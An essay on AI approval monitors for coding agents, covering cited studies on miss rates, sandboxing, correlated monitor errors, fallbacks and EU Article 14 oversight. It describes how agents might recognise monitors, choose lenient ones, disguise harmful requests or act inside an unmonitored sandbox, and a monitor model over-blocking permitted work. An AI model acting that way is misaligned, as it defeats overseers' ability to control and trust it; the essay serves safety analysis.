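In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents' monitors can distinguish actions within the permitted scope from those beyond it. They gave Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Claude Code's monitor blocked 46 per cent of the actions beyond the permitted scope and 37 per cent of those within it. Codex's blocked 7 and 10 per cent, and Qwen Code's blocked 20 and 31 per cent. None of these differences was statistically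 significant, so the test gives no good evidence that the monitors could distinguish the two kinds of action.

The monitors had little information to judge by. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule the agent broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. A careful person given the same request could not have known which files to delete either. Claude Code's monitor did much better in Anthropic's own study, where the commands were clearly dangerous whatever the user had meant.

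In control terms, the monitors had no target to compare the agent's actions against. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could touch, the monitors' miss rates fell from 67–92 per cent to 8–26 per cent, and they blocked fewer permitted actions. The agents improved even more, proposing no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs with the added sentence. These results are a best case, because the added sentences contained the same rules the researchers used for scoring, and real users will forget some limits. Still, writing down the limits takes little effort and helps both the agent and the monitor.

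### Widening authority in stages

Engine makers let electronics make small adjustments to a mechanical control before they gave electronics full authority. An AI developer could similarly start with an agent that can do little damage, and widen its permissions as evidence about the monitor builds up. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a condition for each step: every safety requirement should have a measurable signal, a response planned in advance and a named person who handles problems.

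OpenAI's Codex already limits authority in this way. It works in a sandbox, an isolated area where it can edit files and run local commands, and it needs approval to go outside. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. The monitor reviews the other 720 and refuses seven. The sandbox limits the harm when the monitor is wrong, just as designers limited the harm from faulty early yaw dampers by allowing them only a few degrees of movement. Anthropic also keeps some decisions away from its monitor, which should never approve sending secrets or private code outside the organisation. A user who wants to do this has to run the command personally or leave auto mode.

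AI systems may change too often to build up a service record. Claude Code's monitor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026, but on Claude Sonnet 5 in the version that Yang and colleagues tested. By the rule of three, it takes about 300,000 actions without a serious miss to show that such misses happen less than once in 100,000 actions. A popular agent can produce that many actions quickly, but someone also has to check them for harm that the monitor missed, and strictly speaking, the count restarts with each new model.

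Developers can replay recorded actions through each new monitor, which is far cheaper than flying an aircraft for thousands of hours. But a replay doesn't include any new actions that a new agent would choose. The same monitor can also give different results on the same actions. Yang and colleagues ran Claude Code's monitor three times on the same 24 out-of-scope actions, and it missed 13, then 10, then 16.

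### Giving the monitor its own information

The 737 MAX crashes showed the danger of acting on one sensor, and the Perpignan crash showed that two sensors with the same fault can outvote a working one. AI monitors can have the same problem. In an example from *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026), an agent proposes to pay a supplier's invoice. If three language models all judge the payment by reading the same invoice email, a forged email can fool all three, so in effect they are a single monitor. Checking the account number against the company's own records would be a more independent test. The paper finds that published monitor designs rarely use independent inputs.

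Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had pairs of models judge the same factual claims and found a correlation of about 0.25 between their errors. If two monitors each miss a share p of dangerous actions, and r is the correlation between their misses, both miss the same action with probability

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If p is 10 per cent, two independent monitors would both miss 1 per cent of dangerous actions. If r is 0.25, they would both miss about 3.3 per cent. Judging claims differs from judging actions, so this figure is only an illustration. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but did not remove the shared blind spot. Reading the models' internal activity instead of their answers reduced shared mistakes, but only because the readings were more accurate, as their errors were at least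 as correlated as those in the answers.

In all three products that Yang and colleagues tested, the agent and the monitor came from the same company, and in Qwen Code they were the same model.

More information can also make a monitor worse, which is partly why Anthropic withholds the results of earlier actions from its own monitor. Yang and colleagues tested nine models on the same actions with different inputs. With the users' original requests, adding tool results raised the overall miss rate from 58 to 62 per cent. When the requests stated what the agent was allowed to do, the miss rate was 9 per cent, and adding tool results cut it to 2 per cent. For example, knowing who owns a file helps only if the monitor also knows whose files the agent may delete.

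A reasonable compromise is to give the monitor a few facts that the agent cannot write. Anthropic now does this for commands that could discard unsaved work, by sending the monitor the current state of the project's files before the command runs.

### Noticing when a monitor has stopped working

In Ohio in 2003, power grid operators thought the grid was healthy because their alarm system had frozen and no alarms went off. If an AI monitor stopped catching anything, its output would look much the same as if the agent were behaving well. Developers could test for this by sending the monitor a known dangerous action at irregular times, disabled so that it can't run, and alerting someone if the monitor doesn't block it.

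Yang and colleagues found a fault that such a test would not have caught. They replaced the model behind Claude Code's monitor with a more powerful one, Claude Opus 5.5. The new model refused all 197 requests for a slower review, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. The monitor's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but among 224 permitted actions in a separate set of tasks, blocks rose from 23 to 134.

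Blocking an action when the monitor gives no verdict is safer than allowing it, but it can make a broken monitor look strict. Developers therefore need to count missing verdicts separately from decisions to block, and test the monitor with harmless actions as well as dangerous ones.

These checks can reveal a monitor that has failed altogether, but they are much weaker evidence that a working monitor has good judgement. A monitor might block every planted deletion and still miss an unfamiliar way of leaking data. A monitor that is itself a language model might also learn to recognise the planted cases.

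### A fallback that doesn't need a prepared person

On Air France 447, the computers handed control to pilots who had little time to work out what was wrong. An AI monitor's fallback should therefore keep the system safe even if no person responds, usually by blocking the action.

Claude Code's next step, going back to asking the user after repeated blocks, is less convincing because the testers in Anthropic's study approved most dangerous commands. A user who has just seen three blocks in a row has more reason to be careful than those testers did, but it would be safer to let the agent continue reading and remove its permission to change anything. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points to similar "safe modes" in other industries, where a system does less when it is too uncertain to work normally. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) adds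 that operators should always be able to shut an AI system down and undo its changes. If they lose that ability, they should restore it before the system takes any more actions that affect safety.

Stopping an AI agent can also cause harm. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. If a company came to depend on agents for daily operations, stopping them all could be as disruptive as a trading halt. Grid companies choose in advance which customers to disconnect, and companies that rely on agents would similarly need to plan which agents to stop.

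### Testing the whole installation

When Boeing tested an unwanted MCAS movement, it left out the other warnings that a failed sensor would set off. After Britain's 2019 power cut, the grid recovered within minutes, but software on the trains left passengers stranded for hours. In both cases, the trouble came from how the parts worked together. A test of an AI monitor should therefore include the agent, its permissions, the fallback and the people who answer alerts, all set up as they will be in use.

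A narrower test misses problems with delegation, for example. When one agent gives part of a task to another, the second agent receives the instruction as if it came from the user, so everything it does can look authorised. Anthropic therefore has its monitor check the instruction at handover and review the second agent's actions before the results come back. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which unauthorised actions became more common as chains of delegation grew longer, even when the agents completed more of their tasks.

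*The CASE Framework* (2026) sorts public AI incidents by the kinds of control that failed. It finds that 83 per cent involved failures that safeguards on the individual agent could not address. The categories are the framework's own, and a good agent-level safeguard might still have interrupted some of those incidents. The figure supports broader testing, but it does not show that monitors are useless in most incidents.

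No test can cover everything an agent might do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that developers build agents to handle tasks without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list all the possible sequences of actions, and that thorough testing of long tasks costs more than most organisations can afford. Aviation engineers also face failures too rare to test for, but they can at least break a disaster down into component failures and test those. Nobody has a comparable breakdown for a language model's judgement.

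### Agents that recognise the monitor

An AI agent might recognise a test from clues in its surroundings and behave differently, even if nobody programmed it to. An engine cannot learn to recognise an emissions test, so Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that did. Traders do adapt by themselves, and may sell early if they expect a trading halt, but the halt rule and their trades are both public.

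Some early signs suggest that models respond to who is watching. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), most models that could choose their monitor chose the most lenient one, though they gave efficiency as the reason. This does not show that they would evade a monitor they had not chosen. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that language models have learned from text containing many examples of people, organisations and AI systems avoiding oversight.

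A monitor that reads one run of an agent cannot determine whether the agent would have acted differently if it had thought nobody was watching, because that behaviour is by definition a difference between two runs. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) found that monitors could detect such differences only when they received both a second run and an explicit rule for comparing the two. The West Virginia researchers exposed Volkswagen in much the same way, by comparing the same cars on the road and on rollers. But the method works only for differences someone thinks to look for, and only if the agent can't tell that the second run is also a test.

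Companies do not claim that their approval monitors catch deliberate evasion. Anthropic tuned its monitor to catch overeager agents and honest mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review, the monitor in Codex, does not protect against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't monitor. The engineering lessons are therefore much more useful for catching mistakes than for catching deliberate evasion.

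### Whether monitors should take over routine checks

The case for automated monitors is that people do the same job badly. In Anthropic's study, people stopped far fewer dangerous commands than the monitor did. OpenAI reports that Auto-review refused the agent's action in 90.3 per cent of artificial cases in which the agent overstepped, and that Codex stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than before. If people approve almost everything, asking them takes time and adds little safety.

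Keeping a person alongside the monitor does not always help. Wilson and colleagues, in their paper criticising talk of "the loop", cite a survey of more than a hundred studies which found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was largest where the AI alone was better than the person. That supports leaving routine approvals to the monitor.

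*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) argues more narrowly that even an imperfect AI system can be a useful second check, as long as its errors differ from those of the people it works with. People overlook hazards when they are tired or have grown used to them, the paper argues, and an AI system does not tire in the same way. This argument supports adding a monitor but not removing the person, and the figures from Anthropic's study suggest that people and monitors miss some of the same problems.

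The main problem is deciding what counts as routine. Deleting a file is routine if it belongs to the user but may be serious if it belongs to a colleague. The monitors that Yang and colleagues tested could not reliably distinguish these cases. Someone has to define what is routine before the monitor can apply the definition. Removing people from routine checks also leaves them less familiar with the work when an unusual case reaches them, as Bainbridge warned.

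### Whether to redesign human oversight instead

Mitchell and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same human weaknesses. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who rely on agents for a long time lose the knowledge and attention they need to supervise them. They want developers to add pauses at important decisions and to design interfaces that help people regain their understanding of a task. They also want employers to rotate supervisors, train them to recognise fatigue and have them keep up the skills that the agent now uses.

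The evidence for the diagnosis is reasonable but indirect. Some of it comes from essay writing and developers' self-reports, and much of the rest comes from older kinds of automation. The evidence for the remedies is weaker. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias in earlier studies, and many Claude Code users had already switched off a check that slowed them down. Extra pauses could lead more people to switch off checks.

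A more promising idea is to change what people oversee. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish between overseeing individual outputs as they appear, overseeing how the system performs over time, and checking that it meets legal and contractual duties. Someone who reviews a week of blocked and allowed actions has time to think, and can change the rules or have the model retrained. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that people who only react to an agent's actions will reach a limit, so they should do more of the work beforehand. Power grid operators already divide the work this way, deciding on reserves the day before and leaving the first seconds of a failure to automatic governors.

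### What EU law requires of the human overseer

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for the purposes listed in Annex III and AI used as a safety component in some regulated products. The ability to run commands does not by itself make a coding agent high-risk.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. As set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to this task must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

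- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts "in a safe state"

Two people normally have to confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control.

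The duty does not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the high-risk rules but left the wording of Article 14 unchanged. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, and the standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still a draft.

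*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) stresses that a person placed beside an automated system must be able to override it. It cites draft Commission guidelines that apply the same reasoning to classification, so a company could not avoid the high-risk class by adding a reviewer who has no real power to overturn the result.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that Article 14 of the EU AI Act presupposes a degree of control that is difficult to establish over agents in practice. A person who can press a stop button but can't follow what the agent is doing has the authority that the law requires but not the understanding. Article 14 also sets no minimum catch rate, whereas the FAA sets a numerical limit for engine controls. An automated monitor seems to be one of the technical measures that a provider may build in, but it cannot replace the people whom Article 14 requires.

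### Whether the control-loop comparison misleads

Wilson and colleagues object to the comparison itself. They argue that AI decision systems usually lack feedback on the effect of each correction. If a bank's software refuses a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Calling this a loop suggests that the process corrects its own mistakes, but a mistaken refusal may never be discovered. They also warn that companies can use the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system sound safer than it is.

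The objection is sound for one-off decisions about people, but weaker for agents. A coding agent runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next step, so its actions feed back into its behaviour. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* treats an agent as a closed loop for this reason, and proposes independent checks that the agent cannot waive. Overseers also have to act in time, as a steam engine's attendant did. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* says that they must be able to detect and stop a dangerous action faster than the AI system can carry it out.

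But the result that returns to the agent shows whether the command worked, not whether it harmed anyone. An approval monitor also allows or blocks an action rather than correcting it gradually, so the mathematics of gain and stability is little help. The control that US brokers must apply to orders before they reach an exchange is a closer model than the governor. It compares each order with limits that people have set in advance. It also has to be connected to something that can stop the order, which Knight Capital's limit was not.
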